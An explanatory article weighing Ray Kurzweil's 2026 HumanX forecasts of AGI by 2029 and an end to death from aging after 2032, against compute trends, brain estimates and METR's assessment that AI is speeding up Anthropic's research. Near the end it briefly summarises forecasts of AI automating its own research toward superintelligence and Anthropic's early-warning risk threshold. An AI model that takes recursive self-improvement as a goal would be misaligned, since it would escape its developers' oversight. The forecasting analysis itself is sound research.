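# Ray Kurzweil's HumanX forecast: AGI by 2029 and an end to death from aging after 2032

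## What Kurzweil said at HumanX, and what the words mean

Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) is an American inventor and futurist who has argued for decades that machines will reach human-level intelligence and that people will then merge with them. At the HumanX conference in San Francisco in April 2026, he predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks, will arrive by 2029 at the latest. He also predicted that people will stop dying of aging after 2032 because medicine will progress much faster.

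Kurzweil connects the two forecasts because he expects AI to do much of the medical research. But AGI could arrive by 2029 and people could still die from aging for another century. AGI depends on computers and software, while ending death from aging also depends on what treatments can do inside a human body and how soon anyone can show that they work.

### The conference and the two remarks

HumanX is a trade conference for companies that build or buy AI. It began in Las Vegas in 2025, and its San Francisco edition ran from April 6 to 9, 2026, at Moscone Center South. HumanX counted more than 6,800 attendees. Kurzweil had two sessions, both with his son Ethan, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Chemistry. One was a main-stage conversation titled "The Next Human-AI Era Starts at Home". The other was an audience Q&A, which HumanX's *Event Agenda* lists for April 7 from 3:45 to 4:25 p.m.

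Future Nexus' *HumanX* (2026), an April 9 dispatch from the conference, quotes Kurzweil's prediction that "AGI is going to happen, certainly by the latest, by 2029."

The wording of the remark on aging is less certain. It comes from Worth's *The Accelerationist and the Steward*, a magazine report that appeared the month after the conference. The reporter quotes Kurzweil on the present: "Right now, you go forward a year, you lose a year of your longevity." The reporter then paraphrases his forecast that by 2032, advances in medicine and biotechnology will give back more than a year of life expectancy for each year a person lives, and that after that "you stop dying of aging." Those last words are the reporter's. They may be a fair summary of what Kurzweil said, but nobody should hold him to the exact phrase, because it is a larger claim than the predicted gain in life expectancy.

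Kurzweil has given the same date elsewhere, which confirms that it is his. MIT News reported a lecture in October 2025 in which he said that by roughly 2032, scientific progress will give people back a full year for each year they live through. Ynetnews reported the same forecast in July 2026, three months after HumanX, with "perhaps" before the year.

It is unclear which session each remark came from. Worth's reporter describes a question-and-answer session with both Kurzweils and a moderator, Shirin Ghaffary of Bloomberg. The conference agenda lists no moderator for the April 7 questions, so the reporter may have been describing the main-stage conversation. Future Nexus doesn't say which session its quotation came from. This matters mainly because two accounts of "what Kurzweil said at HumanX" may describe different conversations.

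That could explain why two reports disagree on a third forecast, about linking brains to computers. Future Nexus' *Overheard At HumanX 2026* (2026) quotes him saying of AI, "It's going inside your brain by the early 2030s." Worth gives the date as the late 2030s, with molecule-sized robots travelling through the capillaries to connect the brain to the cloud. The quotation is better evidence than the paraphrase, but one misheard word would account for the difference. Together, the two reports support only a date in the 2030s.

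Kurzweil also said that the argument over AGI had changed. As he remembered it, people in 1999 disputed whether it would happen. Now, he said, everybody accepts that it will, and "the controversy is whether or not it's good for people." He said the benefits will outweigh the harms. "Everybody" is an exaggeration, and many researchers who expect AGI still dispute the date.

### Kurzweil's career and interests

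Kurzweil was known as an engineer before he was known as a forecaster. HumanX's speaker page, *Ray Kurzweil*, credits him as principal inventor of the first flatbed scanner to use a CCD light sensor, the first software that could read print in any ordinary typeface, and the first machine that read print aloud to blind people. It also lists a music synthesizer that could imitate a grand piano and the first large-vocabulary speech recognition program to go on sale. Several of these inventions solve pattern recognition problems, which were central to AI long before current systems. HumanX says he has worked in AI for 63 years.

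Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) set out the forecast of human-level machine intelligence by 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) extended the timeline to 2045 and made him famous outside computing. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) defended both dates in light of recent AI. He is now writing *AGI Is Here!*, which he plans to publish in January 2029.

He has worked at Google since 2012, where his title is now principal researcher and AI visionary. He also has a role at the robotics firm Beyond Imagination. In July 2026 his own company entered a joint venture with Praxis AI to launch RAI, which *Ray Kurzweil Unveils RAI* (Kurzweil Technologies, 2026) describes as a "Human-First Digital Twin". In September he became an adviser to Subsense, a California company that wants to connect brains to computers without surgery.

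In *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, Oreskovic (2026) describes the Subsense method. A person would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. Once the particles reached the brain, a cap with magnetic coils would steer them to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The company has raised $27 million and is still doing preclinical work, some of it on mice. The cap it showed visitors was a non-working mock-up. Oreskovic judges that the technology is years away, if it ever leaves the laboratory.

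So Kurzweil earns part of his living from work tied to the future he predicts. This is weak evidence against his forecasts, because most of them are much older than the contracts. For example, Subsense (2026) announced his appointment with a quote from 2003 in which he favored tiny robots over surgical implants for extending the brain.

His interest in the aging forecast is more personal. He was 78 at the time of the conference and will be 84 in 2032, so by his own reckoning he needs to live another six years. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) records his remark that dying before the breakthrough "would be a setback." He takes many supplement pills every day to try to live that long.

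### The terms and their dates

**AGI (2029).** An AGI could take on nearly any mental task that a person can, including unfamiliar ones, unlike AI that does one kind of job, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Definitions differ beyond that, and Kurzweil's own has become more demanding. In a 2022 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he described 2029 as the year when computers will pass the Turing test. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, a summary of one of his later interviews, he now says AGI requires expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine ideas across them.

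The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the **Turing test** in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. The difficulty depends mostly on how long the conversation lasts and how much the judge knows about the weaknesses of machines. Kurzweil moved past the test because it only requires a machine to match an ordinary person. His newer standard is expertise in thousands of fields, which no human being has, but he has kept the same date for his forecast.

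**The singularity (2045).** Kurzweil uses this word for the point when humans who have merged with AI have multiplied their intelligence about a millionfold. (The Lifeboat Foundation summary gives a thousandfold, so the figure is best read as "enormously".) Other writers often use the word for a runaway process in which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. The brain connections Kurzweil expects in the 2030s are the step between AGI and his version of the singularity. Both of his HumanX forecasts could come true without the singularity.

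**Longevity escape velocity** (2032) is the point at which medical progress adds at least one year to remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. Remaining life expectancy is the average number of further years that people of a given age can expect to live. Suppose it is 20 years for some group. Without medical progress, the survivors will have a little over 19 years left a year later. (The figure is above 19 because the average no longer includes those who died during the year.) At escape velocity, a year of medical progress makes up the loss, so the figure is still 20. The name comes from rocketry, where escape velocity is the speed at which a craft can escape a planet's gravity without further thrust.

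Reaching this point would not by itself end death from aging. An adult's yearly risk of dying rises steeply with age. At the threshold, that risk would stop rising but would not fall. People who were 80 when medicine reached the threshold would keep dying at about the rate of 80-year-olds today, mostly of the same diseases. To end those deaths, medicine would have to advance well past the threshold and lower the risk for people who are already old.

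Kurzweil expects people to grow biologically younger as the years pass. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him telling an audience that "you'll actually go backwards in time". Asked whether anyone in the room would live for five hundred years, he answered "Absolutely", provided that they were still alive in five years. At the time, he expected escape velocity in 2029, three years earlier than the date he gave at HumanX. His 2032 forecast therefore has two steps, reaching escape velocity and then reversing aging, and the phrase "stop dying of aging" depends on the second. Even then, people would die of accidents, violence and infections.

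### Where the 2029 date comes from

"In 1999, I predicted 2029 for AGI and I still predict 2029," Kurzweil told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis on a podcast, as transcribed in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*. The term AGI was not yet in general use in 1999. Kurzweil forecast human-level machine intelligence then, and later called it AGI.

In remarks on the LifeArchitect page *Ray Kurzweil*, he adds that Stanford organised a conference in 2000 because of the prediction. He says several hundred AI experts came, and about 80% of them agreed that machines would reach human-level intelligence but thought it would take a hundred years, while he alone kept to 2029. This is his own recollection of an event in which he was the central figure, and should be treated as such. Others, including Worth's reporter, repeat the story without adding independent evidence for the numbers.

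Some accounts date the forecast to 1989, most likely because they confuse it with his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in the late 1980s. The better date is 1999, which Kurzweil himself gives.

One source, a profile of Kurzweil in Fortune (2007), gives an earlier date, reporting that he predicted computers would surpass human intelligence by 2027. He may have wavered, but the figure was more probably a slip, or a forecast of something slightly different, because he had already made a commitment to 2029 that was hard to revise. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a strict version of the Turing test by that year.

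At HumanX, Kurzweil repeated the AGI date he had forecast 27 years earlier. He supported it with the chart of computing power per dollar that he has shown for much of the time since. As he tells it, the date seemed wildly early in 2000. By 2026, many people in the industry expected AGI sooner than he did.

The words "by the latest" reflect that change. They make 2029 a deadline instead of an estimate, so the forecast would be wrong only if AGI came later. Kurzweil had been moving toward this position before HumanX. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he said that 2029 was starting to look conservative. On the Diamandis podcast, he thought Elon Musk's date of 2026 was too soon to convince people, but said 2027 or 2028 might convince them.

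The publication date of his next book suggests the same. *AGI Is Here!* comes out in January 2029, so its title will be accurate that day only if AGI has arrived by the end of 2028. The deadline he gave at HumanX is looser and, on an ordinary reading, runs to December 31, 2029. Kurzweil gave no probability for it beyond the word "certainly".

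## Kurzweil's case for 2029: the growth of computing power

Kurzweil bases his date on a chart of how many calculations per second a dollar buys, after inflation, from 1939 to the present. He argues that computing power per dollar has grown exponentially for more than eighty years, through several kinds of hardware, and that the human brain does a finite amount of computing, which scientists can estimate. If the growth continues, he says, anyone can use the chart to work out the year when a cheap computer will match that amount. He expects better software to then turn the raw capacity into human-level ability.

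The evidence for the growth is very good. It gets weaker from there, and the last step rests mostly on judgment.

### The trend and the law behind it

Kurzweil says he noticed the trend in 1983, when he was tracking the progress of computers to time the release of his inventions. He calls the general pattern the law of accelerating returns, which he defines in *The Singularity Is Nearer* as the tendency of information technologies to get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. For example, engineers use existing computers to lay out new chips. He considers Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to be part of a longer trend. It began with electromechanical relays and continued through vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expects some new technology to continue the trend when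 transistors can shrink no further.

The mathematical appendix to his 2005 book, *SingularityisNear Appendix*, puts the idea into equations. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W. He also assumes that W grows at a rate proportional to V, since people use computers to learn how to build better ones:

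V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

This is ordinary exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time. He adds that total spending on computers also grows exponentially, which speeds up the growth of knowledge. The result is a double exponential, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

The record since 1939 fits the simpler version better. In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, which LifeArchitect transcribes, Kurzweil put the total gain at 75 quadrillion-fold (7.5 × 10¹⁶). The starting point is the Z2, a relay computer that the German engineer Konrad Zuse built in 1939. It managed about 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar, or one calculation every 40 hours for each dollar of its price. The end point is an Nvidia chip from 2024, at roughly half a trillion. (Transcripts of his talks garble these values, but this pair gives the ratio he states, allowing for rounding.)

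A gain of that size is about 56 doublings, since 2⁵⁶ is 7.2 × 10¹⁶. Over the 85 years from 1939 to 2024, that comes to one doubling every 18 months, or growth of about 58% a year.

Kurzweil's 2024 book also gives figures for shorter periods. It reports a gain of 1.6 trillion-fold between 1959 and about 2023, 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, and 11,200-fold between 2005 and about 2023. These imply doubling times of 19, 18 and 16 months, so growth may have sped up slightly. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), an investor's blog post with an updated version of the chart, describes a sharper acceleration. It calls the trend a double exponential, with a doubling every two years over the whole period and every year for the latest thirty. If annual doubling had continued from 2005, the gain by 2023 would have been about 260,000-fold, more than twenty times what Kurzweil reports.

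Kurzweil plots the best machines of their day, and the sources for his 2005 chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, include computing magazines, online timelines and a history of US Army computers. An independent estimate is therefore a useful check. In *The Progress of Computing*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2001) found that computer performance per dollar grew by an average of 55% a year between 1940 and 2001. At that rate it doubles every 19 months, almost the same as Kurzweil's rate.

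Kurzweil writes that the trend goes back at least to the 1880s, but Nordhaus found that efficiency improved perhaps tenfold in the whole century before the Second World War, and that the improvement then sped up sharply. Kurzweil's chart starts at about the time the fast growth began. This weakens his claim to have found a law of how information technology develops, rather than a long and very regular trend that began with programmable computers. It has little effect on his forecast for 2029, which needs the trend to last only a few more years.

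Absolute values are less reliable than growth rates. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, which compares several independent series, notes that the vertical axis of one of Nordhaus's charts appears to be off by about seven orders of magnitude. Such an error does not change the growth rate, but the next step of Kurzweil's argument depends on absolute values as well, because he compares computers with a brain.

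### How much computing a brain does

In 1999, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity by taking 100 billion neurons, each with about 1,000 connections, and assuming that each connection could perform 200 calculations per second. That gives 2 × 10¹⁶, or 20 quadrillion, calculations per second. In 2005 he gave a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ and used the top of it to be cautious. By 2024 he favored a figure near the bottom. The firing rate explains much of the difference, because 200 times a second is close to a typical neuron's maximum and the average is nearer to once a second.

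Other researchers' estimates range from well below Kurzweil's to far above it. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how much computing a machine needs to detect edges and motion as well as the retina does, then scaled that up in proportion to the brain's mass and got 10¹⁴. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared several methods and thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, considered a harder task, simulating a particular brain. They estimated that this would take about 10¹⁸ if the simulation only has to reproduce the spikes of individual neurons, and 10²² or more if it has to include the electrical behavior inside each cell.

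These numbers measure different things. A program that does what a brain does might need far less computing than a copy of the brain, just as a calculator can add without simulating neurons. It might also need more, if the brain uses efficient methods that programmers haven't discovered. Counting synapses can't settle the matter, because nobody knows how much of the activity at a synapse is useful computation.

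Because the trend is exponential, even large disagreements of this kind move the crossing date relatively little. A hundredfold error equals 6.6 doublings, which at 18 months each shifts the date by about ten years. The table starts from Kurzweil's 2024 figure of about 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000 and uses the 18-month doubling time to estimate earlier and later years.

| Calculations per second | Whose estimate | When $1,000 buys it |
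|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec; Kurzweil in 2024 | 2020–21 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith | 2025–26 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil in 2005 | 2030–31 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil in 1999 | 2032 |
| 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 2040–41 |

A large error in the brain estimate would not delay Kurzweil's date by centuries, but a ten-year shift is still large for a forecast that names a single year. On the published estimates, the crossing could fall anywhere from six years ago to fourteen years from now.

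The $1,000 figure made sense in 1999 as the price of a home computer, but companies that train AI spend billions. On the same trend, a budget a million times larger buys any given level of computing power about 30 years earlier.

### The forecast for 2019

The chart has already been tested once, by a forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that a $1,000 computer (in 1999 dollars) would roughly match the brain's computing capacity by 2019. At the time, Kurzweil estimated that capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

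Computing power fell short of the prediction for 2019. Working back from the 2024 figure at 18 months per doubling gives about 5 × 10¹³ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2019. Adjusting for inflation since 1999 raises this to about 9 × 10¹³, still some 200 times too low. Actual products match this estimate fairly well. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card with a list price of $999 in late 2018, could perform about 10¹⁴ calculations per second on the low-precision numbers that neural networks use, and roughly an eighth as many at ordinary precision.

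The growth rate was the main problem. Kurzweil started from neural-network chips that in 1997 delivered about 2 billion calculations per second for $2,000. He assumed that this would double every year, so that 23 doublings would bring it to the level of a brain by 2020. At 18 months per doubling, there was time for only about 15. (For an ordinary personal computer, the same book gave 2025.)

With the lower estimate of the brain's computing power that Kurzweil favored in 2024, the 2019 forecast would be off by a year or two at most. There are decent scientific reasons for the lower figure, but he revised it after the fact, so the forecast should count as a miss on the terms he set. The argument is also loose enough that two errors of a hundredfold or more, one in the growth of computing power and one in the brain estimate, can cancel out and leave the predicted date unchanged.

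### Whether hardware brings the software

A computer that matches the brain's capacity still needs the right software to achieve general intelligence. In November 2011, Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's 2005 figure for a brain. It was useful for simulating weather and materials but was no closer to general intelligence than its predecessors.

A month earlier, Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves had published the best-known version of this objection, *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They accepted that hardware would probably keep improving. But they argued that software as capable as a person would first require a detailed scientific understanding of how human thinking works, and that such science doesn't advance exponentially. They expected it to slow down because of what they called the "complexity brake". As researchers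 learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they find more special cases and need more elaborate theories. Allen and Greaves also pointed out that AI programs of the time were brittle, performing well on a narrow task but failing just outside it. They were arguing against a singularity in 2045, but their objection applies more strongly to AGI by 2029.

Kurzweil answered within days in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011). He denied that software stands still and cited a planning problem that the mathematician Martin Grötschel had studied. The problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988, but took about a minute by 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

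Kurzweil replied to the complexity brake argument that the brain's design must fit in the human genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Much of the brain's detail repeats the same patterns, so engineers would not have to understand every connection separately.

The planning example shows that algorithms can improve faster than hardware, but not that they will do so on every problem. Planners already had an exact definition of a correct solution, which nobody had for general intelligence. The genome argument is weaker because the size of a genome is a poor guide to how hard it is to work out what its instructions produce. Those instructions grow a brain inside a body that supplies the rest of the machinery, and the brain then learns for twenty years.

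In his later account of AI's history, Kurzweil concedes part of Allen's point. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers tried to build intelligence out of hand-written rules. Kurzweil writes that this approach hit a "complexity ceiling", where correcting one mistake tended to cause several others. Faster computers could not solve this problem, since 10 rules have 1,023 possible combinations and 100 rules have more than 10³⁰.

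Another of Kurzweil's examples is the General Problem Solver of 1959, which looked for proofs by combining axioms. With ten axioms to choose from at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible proofs. A computer of 1959, checking 100,000 a second, would have needed some 30 million years to try them all. At the speed Kurzweil gives for a Google system of 2023, the job takes about four seconds. For a 40-step proof, however, the same Google system would need hundreds of times the age of the universe. Sixty-four years of hardware progress added about 14 steps to the proofs a computer could search in the same time, and a better way to search would have helped much more.

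The solution was to let programs learn from examples. In 1964, Kurzweil visited Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell. Rosenblatt had built the Perceptron, a neural network with a single layer of artificial neurons. It could recognize printed letters, but it did badly when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt told Kurzweil that stacking many layers would fix this, but he had not tried it, and he died in 1971. Networks with many layers became widely successful only in the 2010s, when computing power and training data were cheap enough to make them work.

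This is the best evidence for Kurzweil's view of software. The central idea was available half a century early, and lack of hardware was a large part of what held it back. Researchers also had to find good ways to train many layers and to collect the data. Still, the history counts against Allen, because today's language models learn mainly by predicting text, and their makers did not first need a theory of human thought. In 2005, Kurzweil had instead expected much of the software to come from scanning brains and copying their methods.

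### What has driven recent progress

Kurzweil now holds that the total gain in computation is "hardware times software". Recent evidence suggests that software has been the larger factor.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this figure covers all stages of training. In a reply to that post, the user Vladimir_Nesov reasonably cautions that "most" does not rule out the largest models having used more.

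Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports the most telling of Kaplan's data. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, and they measure its errors with a number called the loss. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data, so comparisons between them are rough.

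The timing also suggests that cheaper computing doesn't fully explain recent progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best models' scores began improving 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. Price-performance had no comparable jump that year. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing, but developers had to invent a productive way to use it.

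Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, meaning that developers need about a sixth as much computing each year to reach the same capability. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for a far higher rate, although one objection raised in discussion of the post is that its method overestimates. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with the twofold improvement that Kurzweil's trend would give over the same period.

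"Hardware times software" leaves out spending, which has mattered more than cheaper chips. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. If spending grows fourfold a year and the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.6-fold, a company's computing power grows more than sixfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the trend on Kurzweil's chart accounts for only a quarter of that growth, or about an eighth if sixfold algorithmic progress is included. This calculation is rough because the spending covers running models as well as training them, but no plausible correction would make cheaper hardware the main factor.

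Hardware should not be dismissed on these grounds, because many algorithms give substantial gains only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a technique might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If computing power had stopped growing, some of the apparent progress in algorithms would never have shown up.

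Finding good algorithms also takes computing, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the rate of software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling the computing available for experiments speeds up software progress by 37% if human and AI research labor stays the same.

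The accounting can also err in the other direction. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers work hard to keep ever larger clusters of chips busy. From the outside, their success looks like hardware growth, though much of it comes from software. Counting calculations, as Kurzweil does, also misses some of what makes hardware useful. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

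### Whether AGI by 2029 would prove him right about the cause

Kurzweil is right that AI on today's scale needed cheap computing. Without the 11,200-fold gain in computing power per dollar since 2005, a training run that now costs $100 million would cost more than $1 trillion, and nobody would have paid for it.

In 1999 Kurzweil arrived at 2029 by taking a date of 2019 for the hardware from the chart and adding about ten years for the software. The ten years were an informed guess, not based on any curve of past software progress, and the 2019 hardware date was wrong by its own standard. If AGI arrives in 2029, his guess will have been remarkably good, but other people could have reached the same year by other methods.

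The remaining progress also depends little on the trend in the chart. Between HumanX and the end of 2029, price-performance should double two or three times, a gain of about fivefold. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, they would gain more than 700-fold over the same period. A complete halt in price-performance gains would therefore be a modest setback for the forecast, while a halt in algorithmic progress or in investors' willingness to pay could make it fail.

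Kurzweil could answer that the law of accelerating returns was always about more than chips. His 2005 equations include growing expenditure, and better algorithms that help researchers find still better ones are the kind of feedback he has in mind. On that reading, AGI by 2029 would support him. But the support would have to come from measurements of that feedback, such as how much current AI speeds up the work of building its successors, and not from the price of a calculation since 1939.

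## The case that AGI will come before 2029

People who now expect AGI before 2029 point to a feedback loop that Kurzweil himself has described, in which each generation of a technology helps build the next. For most of computing's history this help was modest, because engineers used computers to lay out chips but did the thinking themselves. By 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the research that improves AI. In November, an outside evaluator estimated how much this was speeding up one leading company, and within days several forecasters moved their AGI dates to 2027.

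### How AI research could speed itself up

A company gives its newest model to its own researchers, who use it to write code, run experiments and analyze the results, so they find improvements faster. Those improvements go into the next model, which is more useful for research, so the following round comes sooner. If AI eventually does all of the research, the company can run as many artificial researchers as its computers allow, and hiring no longer limits the pace. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion.

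The loop can also slow down if the work needed for each improvement grows faster than the models speed up research. In an invented example, each new model makes researchers twice as fast, and the first improvement takes 12 months. If each improvement requires one and a half times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each requires three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27.

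### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a research group that tests what AI systems can do. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment for this work, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

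Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The earlier period was itself fast, since Epoch AI found that progress across the whole field sped up at about the time it began.

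METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year.

The estimate is fragile. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models now score close to full marks on many of the benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities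 are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve.

Outsiders can't check most of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

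The scores that Anthropic did allow METR to publish could also reflect a one-time jump from a larger model. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than Opus, previously its largest. A one-time jump would look like acceleration on a graph but would not compound. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support this explanation, but says the scores of the unreleased ones rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump fits quite well if progress afterwards was also 1.63 times as fast as before. So a jump may explain part of the doubling, but probably not all of it.

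The speed-up is easier to measure than to attribute to AI. Tadepalli argues that growth in the computing available for experiments, as opposed to training, explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the speed-up will last only as long as Anthropic can keep buying computers at the same rate.

### What a doubled pace implies

Suppose METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must then have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted report.)

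In Cotra's calculation, capabilities depend on both training computation and algorithms. If each had contributed half of past progress and training computation kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so that making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. (Tadepalli's model gives labor slightly more weight, which would lower this to between 3.5 and seven.)

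Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the speed-up needed after several months is around tenfold, though she calls the figure very uncertain. When asked informally, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

Cotra uses "tenfold speed-up" to mean that each researcher gets ten days of work done in one day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because large teams lose time to coordination. She writes that if the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

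The word "naive" matters because METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, and the parts that people still do limit the speed of the whole. Researchers at Anthropic, however, described signs that AI might soon make such contributions. Cotra's argument still shows why a doubling impressed people who had been sceptical. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold by mid-July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

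### The forecasts that followed

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Five days after METR's report, the group published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By their definition, it arrives when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

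An AI that can do all AI research might still be poor at law or medicine, so it is not necessarily an AGI. The group's other milestone, AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, is closer to AGI, though more demanding than AGI itself. The forecasters put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

Lifland and colleagues start from METR's estimate. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of the change, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That speedup is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then estimated the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher by several methods.

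| What the method extends | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that show a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| The recent rate of improvement in AI's judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| The growing speed-up from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
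| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much more work they get done with AI | Mid-2028 |

All of the dates fall before 2029, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. If the company's recent progress turned out to be a temporary burst, the forecasts would probably all be wrong. A straight-line forecast also assumes that the last part of the work is no harder to automate than the middle.

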